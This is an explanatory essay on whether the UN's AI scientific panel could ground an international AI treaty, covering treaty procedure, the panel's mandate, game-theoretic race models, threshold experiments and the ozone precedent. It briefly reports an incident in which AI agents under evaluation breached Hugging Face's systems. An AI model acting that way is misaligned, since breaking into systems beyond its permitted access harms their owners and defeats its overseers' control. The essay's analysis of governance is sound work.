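# A UN scientific consensus on AI as the factual basis for an international treaty

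## The UN panel, and how treaties are made

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) is a group of 40 experts who review research on artificial intelligence for the world's governments. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

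Some people hope the panel will help bring about an international treaty on AI. They claim that a panel all states recognise could give governments a shared set of facts from which to negotiate. No single state or company could do this, because its rivals would suspect its motives.

People close to the panel have said, fairly cautiously, that its work could give governments a shared factual basis. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, and presented it as a common scientific starting point for discussion. In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel offered nations a "shared scientific foundation" for joint decisions. Tony Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote in the Council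 on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel could give governments shared evidence for making policy if it can balance scientific independence against political legitimacy. A starting point for discussion is still some way from a treaty, and how far depends on what a treaty requires and what powers the panel has.

### How a treaty comes about

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. The UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that a document can be a treaty whether it is called an agreement, a convention or a protocol, as long as the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, had the power to do so, put the result in writing and placed it under international law.

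Several groups have drafted treaties on AI, but a draft has no standing until governments agree to negotiate. The first stage in making a treaty is a mandate, which is a decision by a group of states, or by an organisation they belong to, to hold talks on a particular subject with particular participants. The UN General Assembly gave the mandate for a climate change treaty in December 1990, when it set up a committee of governments to write a convention.

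The negotiators then bargain over the text until they can adopt it, which means fixing its form and content. An international organisation usually adopts a text by a resolution of its main representative body. A specially called conference needs the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

States then sign the treaty, but for most large treaties a signature does not yet bind a state to the terms. It confirms the text and signals that the government intends to continue the process. The only duty it creates is to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to the full obligations when it ratifies the treaty. The time between signing and ratifying allows the government to win approval at home, often from its parliament, and to pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that missed the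 signing can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. States can also attach reservations, which exempt them from particular provisions, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose.

The last step is entry into force. A treaty with many parties typically takes effect once a set number of states have ratified it, sometimes after a further waiting period. The climate convention needed 50 ratifications. Governments adopted its text in May 1992 and began signing it in Rio de Janeiro that June. It took effect in March 1994, three years and three months after the mandate.

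Even after a treaty enters into force, it binds only the states that have consented to it, as the UN Treaty Collection notes. *AI explained*, Dickinson's UN News article on the panel's first report, says that the United States and China together account for roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers. A treaty ratified by every other country could therefore enter into force without covering roughly 90 percent of that computing power. Drafters can guard against this by requiring certain states to ratify before the treaty takes effect, but any one of those states could then block it.

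Governments also choose how much to settle at once. In a framework convention, they agree on aims and institutions and leave specific duties to later agreements called protocols. In the standard example, the Vienna Convention of 1985 set general objectives for protecting the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added specific obligations. Working in two steps makes each round of treaty-making simpler and faster. It also lets a state accept the framework but stay out of the protocol, as the United States did when it ratified the climate convention but not the Kyoto Protocol.

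A declaration usually creates no legal duties, and governments often choose the word for that reason, as they did with the Rio Declaration of 1992, a statement of principles on environment and development. But the name doesn't determine whether a document is binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a binding treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no binding force in 1948, but some of its provisions have since become customary law, rules that states come to accept as binding through long practice.

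General Assembly resolutions on AI are non-binding. The Assembly can set up a UN body by resolution, as it did with the panel, but it cannot use a resolution to impose a legal duty on a country that develops AI.

### From an advisory report to a contested vote

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023, developed the idea of the panel. According to the United Nations, the group had 39 members from 33 countries, drawn from more than 2,000 nominations, and it had twelve months to recommend how the world should govern AI.

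*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, lists which countries had joined each of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. These included the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 African states.

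The Advisory Body argued that global governance must begin with a common understanding of what AI can do, what risks it carries and what remains uncertain. Companies with expensive laboratories know far more about this than most governments do. Pooling the science globally would be more efficient than having each country repeat the work, and a UN panel could correct misperceptions and build trust between countries that otherwise have little contact on AI. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington says the panel resulted directly from this recommendation.

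The members cited as precedents the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. They also proposed a forum where governments would discuss AI policy, and compared its link with the scientific panel to the link between the yearly UN climate conference and the IPCC. Much of the hope for a treaty rests on this comparison, but the AI forum is not based on a convention. Governments go to the climate conference as parties to a convention they have already ratified, and negotiate there over how to carry it out.

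States took up both proposals within days. On 22 September 2024 they adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad set of commitments on international cooperation, with the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* as an annex. The Compact is a non-binding programme for digital technology with five objectives, ranging from internet access to data governance. In the fifth, on AI, states committed to establishing the panel and starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They left the terms of both to further talks, which Spain and Costa Rica led.

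Those talks ran until the following August. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text that left the panel's working methods open.

The result was resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It provides for less than the Advisory Body had asked for. The advisers wanted policy meetings twice a year, where states could voluntarily report serious AI incidents, and they wanted the panel to issue special reports on new risks and gaps in governance. The Assembly settled on one meeting a year, lasting at most two days, and dropped incident reporting from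 the list of topics. It left the panel free to write briefs on particular themes but did not explicitly ask it to point out gaps in governance.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote, as is usual when no state wants to record its opposition. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as a strong signal that the UN still mattered in a fast-moving field, according to the UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

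The consensus ended less than six months later, in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. Guterres had chosen 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, whom the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed, and the Assembly voted on them as a single list. The vote was 117 in favour and 2 against, the United States and Paraguay, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that China, Russia and the European allies of the United States voted in favour.

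Ukraine abstained, but its representative supported the new panel and objected to one member, an expert whom Russia had nominated. The American vote reflected a broader objection. The United States had let the resolution pass in August, but its representative now objected to the establishment of the panel "as currently constituted" as an overreach of the UN's mandate. The claim about a treaty assumes a panel that all states recognise, and the country with the most AI computing power declined to recognise this one on the day its members were appointed.

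### What the panel may do

The 40 members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. They sit in a personal capacity and do not represent the governments or companies they come from. Under the resolution, no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be a UN employee. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

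Their job is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must give governments one summary report each year, and the co-chairs answer questions in the General Assembly up to twice a year. Between reports, the panel can publish thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on a single subject. These are quicker to produce and, as Oweke points out, go through less scientific scrutiny. The first appeared in September 2026. The accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes an assessment of an incident from that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

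The panel covers only non-military AI. This restriction comes from the Compact, and the resolution extends it to everything the panel and the Global Dialogue do. The Advisory Body had counted autonomous weapons among its concerns, but the panel cannot assess them or anything else armed forces are doing with AI. Governments that feared each other's military programmes would have to get their facts elsewhere. The boundary is unclear, because the resolution does not define military use and the same general-purpose model can write code for a bank or an army.

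The panel's reports must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means they should address the questions governments face without telling them what to decide. The panel could report, for example, how often a given safety test catches dangerous behaviour in a model, but it could not instruct governments to make that test compulsory. Lennon and Mohamed write in *Putting humans at the centre*, another UN News article, that the panel is not a regulator and will neither set rules nor enforce standards. The distinction between informing and advising is not always clear in practice. When the September brief came out, Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, told the press that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which is advice, though very general.

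The panel has no mandate to draft or propose a treaty, and it cannot convene governments to negotiate one. The word "treaty" does not appear in the resolution. To open negotiations, states would have to make a separate decision in the General Assembly or elsewhere, which they could do with or without the panel's findings.

### The Global Dialogue

The panel delivers its yearly report to the Global Dialogue, the UN's annual meeting on AI governance. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend. The UN describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing best practices. Under the resolution, its agenda includes safe and trustworthy AI, help for countries that lack computing power and skills, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the compatibility of different countries' rules.

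The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside other UN events. The first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, within a week of the panel's preliminary report. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* called it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, with over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants in all. The second session will be in New York in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report is due in time for it.

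At the end of each session, its two co-chairs write a summary. Governments do not negotiate the wording, so the summary commits nobody. The co-chairs of the second session must also consult governments in order to "agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. This consultation is the closest the resolution comes to a negotiation, although it would produce an input to later talks rather than a binding text.

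Those understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The review is an obvious occasion for a state to propose a mandate for treaty negotiations. The Assembly may also decide there whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

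## How agreed facts could help states reach an agreement

The hope that the UN panel's findings could lead to a treaty combines several claims, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject others. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Governments have not agreed on an AI treaty partly because they are unsure about the dangers or disagree about them.
2. A scientific assessment can settle the facts that matter most for their decision.
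3. Rival governments will accept the findings, and each will know that the others accept them.
4. Given those facts, each state that matters would rather hold back than race, as long as the others hold back too.
5. The disagreements that remain, over values and over who gains, are small enough for negotiators to settle.

The panel's findings could be the reason for a treaty only if these five claims are all at least roughly true. If some are false, a treaty could still come about another way, for instance if a powerful state pushed one through.

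### How experts influence what states want

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and diplomacy, argued that many theories of international relations are wrong to assume that governments know their countries' interests when a problem is technical. If governments did know, a scientific report could do little for a negotiation. But a minister who does not understand how a chemical affects the ozone layer cannot work out whether the country would gain or lose from a ban. Whoever explains the causes and effects gains some influence over what the country ends up wanting.

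Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise who can play this role. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. A lobby might share most of these, but Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. A profession usually lacks a shared policy project. Economists as a whole are a profession, for example, while the followers of one school, such as the Keynesians, could be an epistemic community.

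The process often begins with a crisis or a scientific surprise, which makes leaders realise that they don't understand a problem. They turn to experts, who explain the likely effects of different policies and who would gain or lose from them. Some leaders then revise their view of what their country needs, and they may persuade other governments. Meanwhile the experts take up posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their understanding of the problem can outlast the crisis.

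Nuclear arms control is probably the closest precedent for AI. In the 1950s and 1960s, a network of technical and social scientists formed in opposition to ballistic missile defences. According to *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), its members agreed on concrete policy goals, kept up links with Soviet scientists and persuaded key American officials, which helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They did not agree on everything, and *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes the American arms control community as a collection of factions that shared some positions against common rivals.

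How far states follow experts still depends heavily on which states have power, and Haas did not claim that experts usually get their way. When experts are divided, politics tends to decide the matter. Leaders can also ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to delay a decision. One study in the same journal issue, on the economic settlement between Britain and the United States after the Second World War, found that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from the main political fights. AI is now close to the centre of such fights. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) pointed out that most of the research looks at groups of scientists, one case at a time. This weakens the evidence, because such studies are better at showing how experts can succeed than how often they do.

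The UN panel is not an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, so its 40 members cannot have a common policy project as a panel. It could still give a wider network of experts a place to form a consensus. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar body, a Commission on Frontier AI, for this purpose. They warned that it would have little research on advanced AI to draw on and would have to resist attempts to politicise it. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel, co-authored the paper.

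In 2021 Stix and Maas also worried that scholars of AI policy were dividing into those concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. Policymakers who see experts quarrelling may treat them as competing interest groups, and the experts then lose the authority that Haas's account depends on.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

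Some assessments change how governments see a problem and others have no visible effect. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) describes a research programme that spent several years studying why. The researchers started with the contents of reports and how institutions make them believable, but soon decided that this was too narrow. In almost every case, the influence came from the process in which scientists, officials and others worked on the problem together, and the report was only the most visible product.

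Clark and colleagues also found that good science was not enough. An assessment needs credibility (its users think the science is sound), relevance (it answers questions they have to decide) and legitimacy (they think it was made fairly and considered their concerns). They concluded that it apparently has to reach a minimum level of all three, and that even then it may have no influence.

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, gave examples of assessments that fell short on salience or legitimacy. The parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions that did not interest them. In its early years, the IPCC lacked legitimacy among participants from developing countries, who objected that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

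A report's users judge whether it is credible, relevant and legitimate, so two governments can reach different conclusions about the same report. Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. One government may see this as a source of expertise and another as a conflict of interest.

It is also hard to improve a report's usefulness, credibility or fairness without harming one of the others. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but the science may look political. If scientists work on their own, they protect their credibility but risk answering questions that officials did not ask. Bringing in more countries can make the process fairer, but it can also widen the subject so much that the report is of little use to any of them.

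International relations scholars have long argued that governments distrust scientific information from abroad because they suspect other states of producing it to gain an advantage. A panel with members from many countries partly answers this suspicion. It is uncertain whether this will work for AI, because nearly all the evidence for the framework comes from environmental problems, and Clark and colleagues chose their cases to develop ideas rather than test them. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* has since applied the same three criteria to health advice, but military and commercial rivalry is much stronger in AI than in most of these fields.

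### Two states and a race

Even if every government accepts a finding, that is not enough for a treaty, because each state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A hypothetical example with two states, A and B, and arbitrary numbers shows how this works.

Each state can either race to build more capable AI or hold back. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. But if either of them races, there is also a probability p of a disaster that costs each state 100. If both hold back, there is no disaster and each scores 0. State A can therefore expect the following results:

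| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −10 − 100p |
| A races | 10 − 100p | −100p |

Suppose both states know that p is 0.05. If B holds back, A expects 5 from racing and 0 from holding back. If B races, A expects −5 from racing and −15 from holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and each expects −5, although each would have had 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever p is below 0.1, because the expected loss from a disaster is then smaller than the gain of 10 from racing alone.

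Now suppose that p is 0.3. If B holds back, racing gives A −20, which is worse than the 0 it gets by holding back. If B races, A still does better by racing too (−30 against −40), because the danger exists anyway and holding back only adds a loss of 10. So each state wants to do whatever the other does. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back, but only if it is confident that the other will too.

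Holding back makes sense for A only if B is likely enough to do the same. It always leaves A 10 worse off in the race itself, because A either gives up a gain of 10 or suffers a loss of 10. It also removes an expected loss of 100p, but only if B holds back as well. If q is the chance that B holds back, restraint is worthwhile for A when 100p × q is at least 10, which means q must be at least 0.1/p. The minimum chance is one in three at p = 0.3, one in five at p = 0.5, and five in six at p = 0.12, just above the dividing line.

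Evidence of a greater danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and after that it reduces how much the two sides need to trust each other.

But A also has to know what B believes. Suppose A's government is convinced that p is 0.3 but thinks B's government puts it at 0.05. A government that believes the lower figure will race whatever happens, so A expects B to race and does the same, even though A takes the danger seriously.

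The same thing can happen when both governments accept the figure of 0.3 but neither is sure that the other does. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B accepts it, and that if B does, it would still hold back only half the time because it has similar doubts about A. Then q is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, slightly less than the one third that A needs, so A races.

A public assessment that both governments have endorsed could break this circle, because each would have seen the other accept it. Secret reports from their own intelligence agencies could not, even if the findings were identical. This is a good reason to want a joint assessment even if each government has excellent scientists of its own.

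A government can endorse a finding without believing it, however. A government that privately believes p is 0.05 would like its rival to hold back, so it has a reason to pretend that it accepts 0.3. Its endorsement is more convincing if the evidence is strong enough to persuade any competent reader, or if the government has already made a sacrifice that only makes sense if it believes the finding.

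If the true value of p is below 0.1, agreement on the facts does not solve the problem. Even if both governments know that p is 0.05, see that they would both gain from restraint, and sign a treaty, each could still gain 5 by cheating, so they need enforcement. If inspectors catch a cheat half the time, for example, the penalty has to be more than 10 to outweigh the gain.

An accurate report can even do harm in this situation. Two governments that wrongly believed p was 0.3, and trusted each other, would hold back and score 0. If a panel then proved it was 0.05, both would race and each would expect −5. An honest panel cannot promise that its findings will strengthen the case for restraint, though supporters of a treaty tend to assume that better science will.

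States may also have unequal stakes. If B could gain 40 rather than 10 by racing alone, its dividing line would be 0.4, and at p = 0.3 it would race even if it agreed with A about every fact. Agreement on the science therefore does not guarantee that each important state would rather hold back. Unlike the two states in the example, however, real governments make many decisions over time, which lets them build trust gradually and respond to cheating.

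### Experiments with a hidden threshold

The example treats the danger as a single known probability. In practice, governments may be unsure how bad a disaster would be or how far they can go before it happens. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that these two kinds of uncertainty affect cooperation very differently.

The two economists recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each student had €11 for buying chips to put into a common pool, and another €20 that nobody could spend, so that no one would lose their own money. Ten chips cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum. The students did not know that the game represented climate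 negotiations, with chips standing for cuts in emissions.

Before buying any chips, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. Ten groups played each of four versions. In the simplest, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. The second version made only the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20. The third made only the threshold uncertain, between 100 and 200 chips, and the fourth made both uncertain. A spinning wheel determined any uncertain values after the students had contributed.

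When the threshold was known, eight of the ten groups avoided disaster if the loss was also known, and all ten did if the loss was uncertain. The two groups that failed did so because one student in each gave far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Of the 20 groups that faced this, 16 contributed so little that disaster was certain, and the other four only reduced its probability to between 80 and 93 percent. Disaster struck all four when the wheel was spun.

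The students still cared about the danger. Groups with an uncertain threshold proposed an average target of about 167 chips, compared with about 150 in the other groups, but then contributed fewer than 80.

A player who holds back one chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05 of income, a net gain of €0.95. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the group is just about to reach it, the missing chip costs the player €15, so nobody wants to hold it back. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the missing chip raises the probability of disaster by only one percentage point, an expected loss of €0.15. Each player is then better off contributing a little less, and when everyone does so, the group fails. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect, because a missing chip still triggers the whole loss, whatever its size.

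This reasoning also predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. The €0.95 a player gains by withholding a chip equals the added expected loss when the threshold lies within a range about 15.8 chips wide (15 divided by 0.95). *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students, using five ranges centred on 150 chips.

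| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The remaining six groups in the 145 to 155 version each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping disaster. In the three wider ranges, only one of the 30 groups had any chance, and that chance was 7 percent.

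In these results, cooperation did not improve steadily as uncertainty fell. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four fifths of the uncertainty but saved no additional groups. Narrowing it from 20 to 10 made most of the difference. Scientists could make great progress in estimating a dangerous threshold for years without affecting the negotiations.

More encouragingly, almost all the students kept their pledges when everyone knew where the danger began, even though nothing forced them to. Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". But Barrett told Climate Central, a climate news organisation, that uncertainty about the threshold would have to fall almost to zero, and that for climate change it never can. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommended other ways to change the incentives, such as the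 Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members.

Students playing for a few euros are a rough model of governments. They all had the same money and stakes, played only once, and could not punish each other. But the experiments isolate one effect, and the arithmetic behind it would also apply to governments.

### What a panel on AI could pin down

For AI, uncertainty about the size of a disaster means not knowing how much harm would follow if people lost control of a powerful system, or if someone used one to attack a country's infrastructure. The experiments suggest that governments could leave this question open if every plausible answer is bad enough. The same is true of the probability in the two-state example. If some experts put p at 0.2 and others at 0.6, their estimates differ by a factor of three, but the states are in an assurance game either way. A panel would only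 need to show convincingly that the danger is past the dividing line, without producing an exact number.

The threshold is the point at which the danger begins, such as the level of capability at which an AI system's developers can no longer contain it. Not knowing where the threshold lies creates the same temptation that made the students fail. A developer that goes one step further than its rivals is sure to gain an advantage, while adding only a little to the risk of crossing it.

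A panel would struggle to locate the point at which danger begins. That point depends on the safeguards around a system as well as on the system itself, and it would fall over time if measured by the computation used in training. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, it falls to about a third in one year. The UN panel reports annually, so even if it set the threshold correctly in one report, the figure would be about three times too high by the next.

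Smaller incidents might serve as a warning, although Barrett and Dannenberg noted that early warning signals in climate science may fail to appear, may be false alarms, and tend to arrive late. The Hugging Face breach, the subject of the UN panel's September brief, may be such a signal. An event like that is good evidence that existing systems can fail in a certain way, but weaker evidence about how much more capable a system would have to be before nobody could stop it.

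Governments could instead set a limit themselves, well short of where they suspect the danger begins, and agree not to exceed it. This would give them something definite to coordinate on. But a state that slightly exceeded the limit would usually suffer no disaster, so fear of disaster would not make states comply. Barrett and Dannenberg thought this was why climate negotiators wanted science rather than politics to set the limit.

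The panel may have more success with facts that affect trust. It could assess how often safety tests miss dangerous behaviour, or whether one country could detect a large training run in another. In the example of two states, findings about detection would bear on q, the chance that the other side is holding back, and on whether penalties for cheating could work. The panel could make such findings without estimating the threshold at which disaster begins. The premise that an assessment can settle the most important facts is therefore doubtful for the threshold, but more plausible for some of the facts that verification depends on.

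### When uncertainty makes bargaining easier

Some scholars think that knowing too much can make it harder for negotiators to agree. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, asked why states manage to create institutions for some shared problems but not for others that look similar. Part of Young's answer was that uncertainty can help. If negotiators can't tell how a rule will affect their own country over the coming decades, they have a reason to choose one that would be acceptable from any position. This "veil of uncertainty" resembles the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, but the negotiators' uncertainty is real.

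In the example of two states, suppose p is 0.3 and one state would gain 40 from racing alone while the other would gain 10, but neither knows which. Each expects an average gain of 25, less than the expected loss of 30 from a disaster, so both prefer restraint if the other agrees. Once an assessment shows which state has the advantage, that state expects a gain of 40, more than the expected loss of 30, and no longer wants the treaty.

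Whether vague science would help states reach an agreement depends on what governments are uncertain about. If a panel explained a danger common to everyone, it would strengthen the case for restraint and still leave governments unsure who would gain most from AI. That uncertainty can make it easier for them to agree, and a panel that forecast which economies would gain most could remove it. The UN panel's mandate covers opportunities as well as risks, so it may do both.

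Other governments already know, without a panel's findings, that the United States and China are ahead in AI. They know much less about where a serious accident would happen or which countries would suffer most from it. Because governments are unsure whether they would be among the worst affected, a safety agreement might be easier to reach than an agreement on sharing the benefits. This uncertainty also gives them a reason to negotiate early. But a state that signs while it is uncertain and later discovers that it has the advantage will be tempted to leave, so the treaty would have to penalize withdrawal.

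### When facts do not settle the argument

Critics have most directly challenged the premise that the remaining disagreements are small enough to settle. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, observed that decades of research on subjects such as nuclear waste and genetically modified crops had often come with more political conflict. Roger Pielke Jr., another American scholar of science policy, has made a related argument.

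Sarewitz argued that nature is complicated enough for good research to produce many different facts, and each side can honestly choose true ones that fit its values. Researchers in different disciplines also look for different things, and these differences tend to match differences in values. Uncertainty therefore often comes from sound bodies of research that do not fit together, so further studies may add to it.

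The paper's main example is the American presidential election of 2000, which was decided by the count in Florida. The question of which candidate received more votes was simple. The certified margin was 537 votes, but machines had rejected more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show no vote or too many. Sarewitz imagined handing the problem to scientists. Statisticians would estimate the machines' error rates, psychologists would study confusing ballot designs, and engineers would test how the punch cards behaved under pressure. They would still have to decide what counts as a vote, and an unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria. The courts settled the matter in 36 days without establishing the true number, and most Americans accepted the result because they accepted the procedure.

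Governments could agree on every sentence in the UN panel's report on AI and still want different treaties, because the report is broad enough for each to choose findings that suit its aims. A government that wants fast growth can accurately quote the findings on productivity, and one that wants tight controls can accurately quote those on dangerous behaviour in tests.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that science can be objective even though values play a part in scientific reasoning, and that recognising those values can help people resolve a controversy sooner. On this view, a panel should state where its judgements depend on values, for example when it decides how much evidence it needs before calling a system dangerous. Governments could then see which of their disagreements are about evidence and which are about how much risk to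 accept.

Another reply is that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Two governments could sign the same rule on testing advanced models, one because it fears losing control of them and the other because it fears that terrorists will use them. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorised agreement, and Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. They proposed this kind of agreement for divided AI scholars, who are easier to bring together than rival states, but states did adopt the Declaration.

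The example of two states also suggests that shared facts are most useful when there is at least one outcome that everyone wants to avoid. In their race, one state's gain is the other's loss, but A and B can still both prefer restraint because they fear the same disaster.

Sarewitz concluded that people have to bring their conflicts over values into the open and settle them politically before science can do much to help. Under this approach, governments negotiating an AI treaty would first agree on what they want to prevent, then ask the panel how likely it is and what would reduce the risk. Loss of control is the most promising candidate for such agreement, because no government benefits from a system that nobody can direct. Surveillance is much less promising, because some governments may buy the technology for the same uses that others consider harmful.

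## What scientific assessments contributed to earlier treaties

When Ho and colleagues proposed a commission on advanced AI, they listed similar existing bodies, including the IPCC and the Scientific Assessment Panel, which reviews ozone research for the UN Environment Programme. Nearly all governments have relied on the work of both, with very different results. Countries have stopped making almost all the chemicals that destroy ozone, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than 60 percent since the IPCC's first report in 1990.

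Judging what an assessment contributed to a treaty requires knowing what scientists had settled by the day governments signed, and what else had changed by then. Governments signed the ozone treaty, the usual example of science leading to agreement, earlier than most people would expect.

### Ozone: cuts before proof

Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s. The gases were cheap and not poisonous, and companies came to use them in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that absorbs much of the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light.

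For the next decade scientists disagreed about how much ozone would be lost. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the chemical company DuPont, reports that the US National Academy of Sciences at first predicted a loss of 16 percent, but lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 percent in its 1982 and 1983 reports. By then the United States had banned CFCs in most aerosols. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, points out that Congress was making decisions about these chemicals while the science was becoming more uncertain.

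Other governments were more reluctant. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, agreeing to cooperate on research and monitoring but accepting no limits on CFCs. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that many people were disappointed.

Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". American and Japanese satellites had missed it because their computers treated readings so far below the predictions as errors and rejected them, according to US Senate testimony by Richard Benedick, formerly the chief American negotiator on ozone (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005).

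About 150 scientists of various nationalities prepared the largest study of the stratosphere up to that time, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which filled three volumes and nearly 1,100 pages. Benedick thought a political solution required a common body of data and analysis. But the scientists could not show that CFCs were already doing damage. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no worldwide loss for at least another 20 years if emissions stayed the same. Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly that might have natural causes.

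Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists were still investigating what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. During the final negotiations, a research expedition flew a converted spy plane through the stratosphere there to find out. The first results came about two weeks after the signing and showed high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet.

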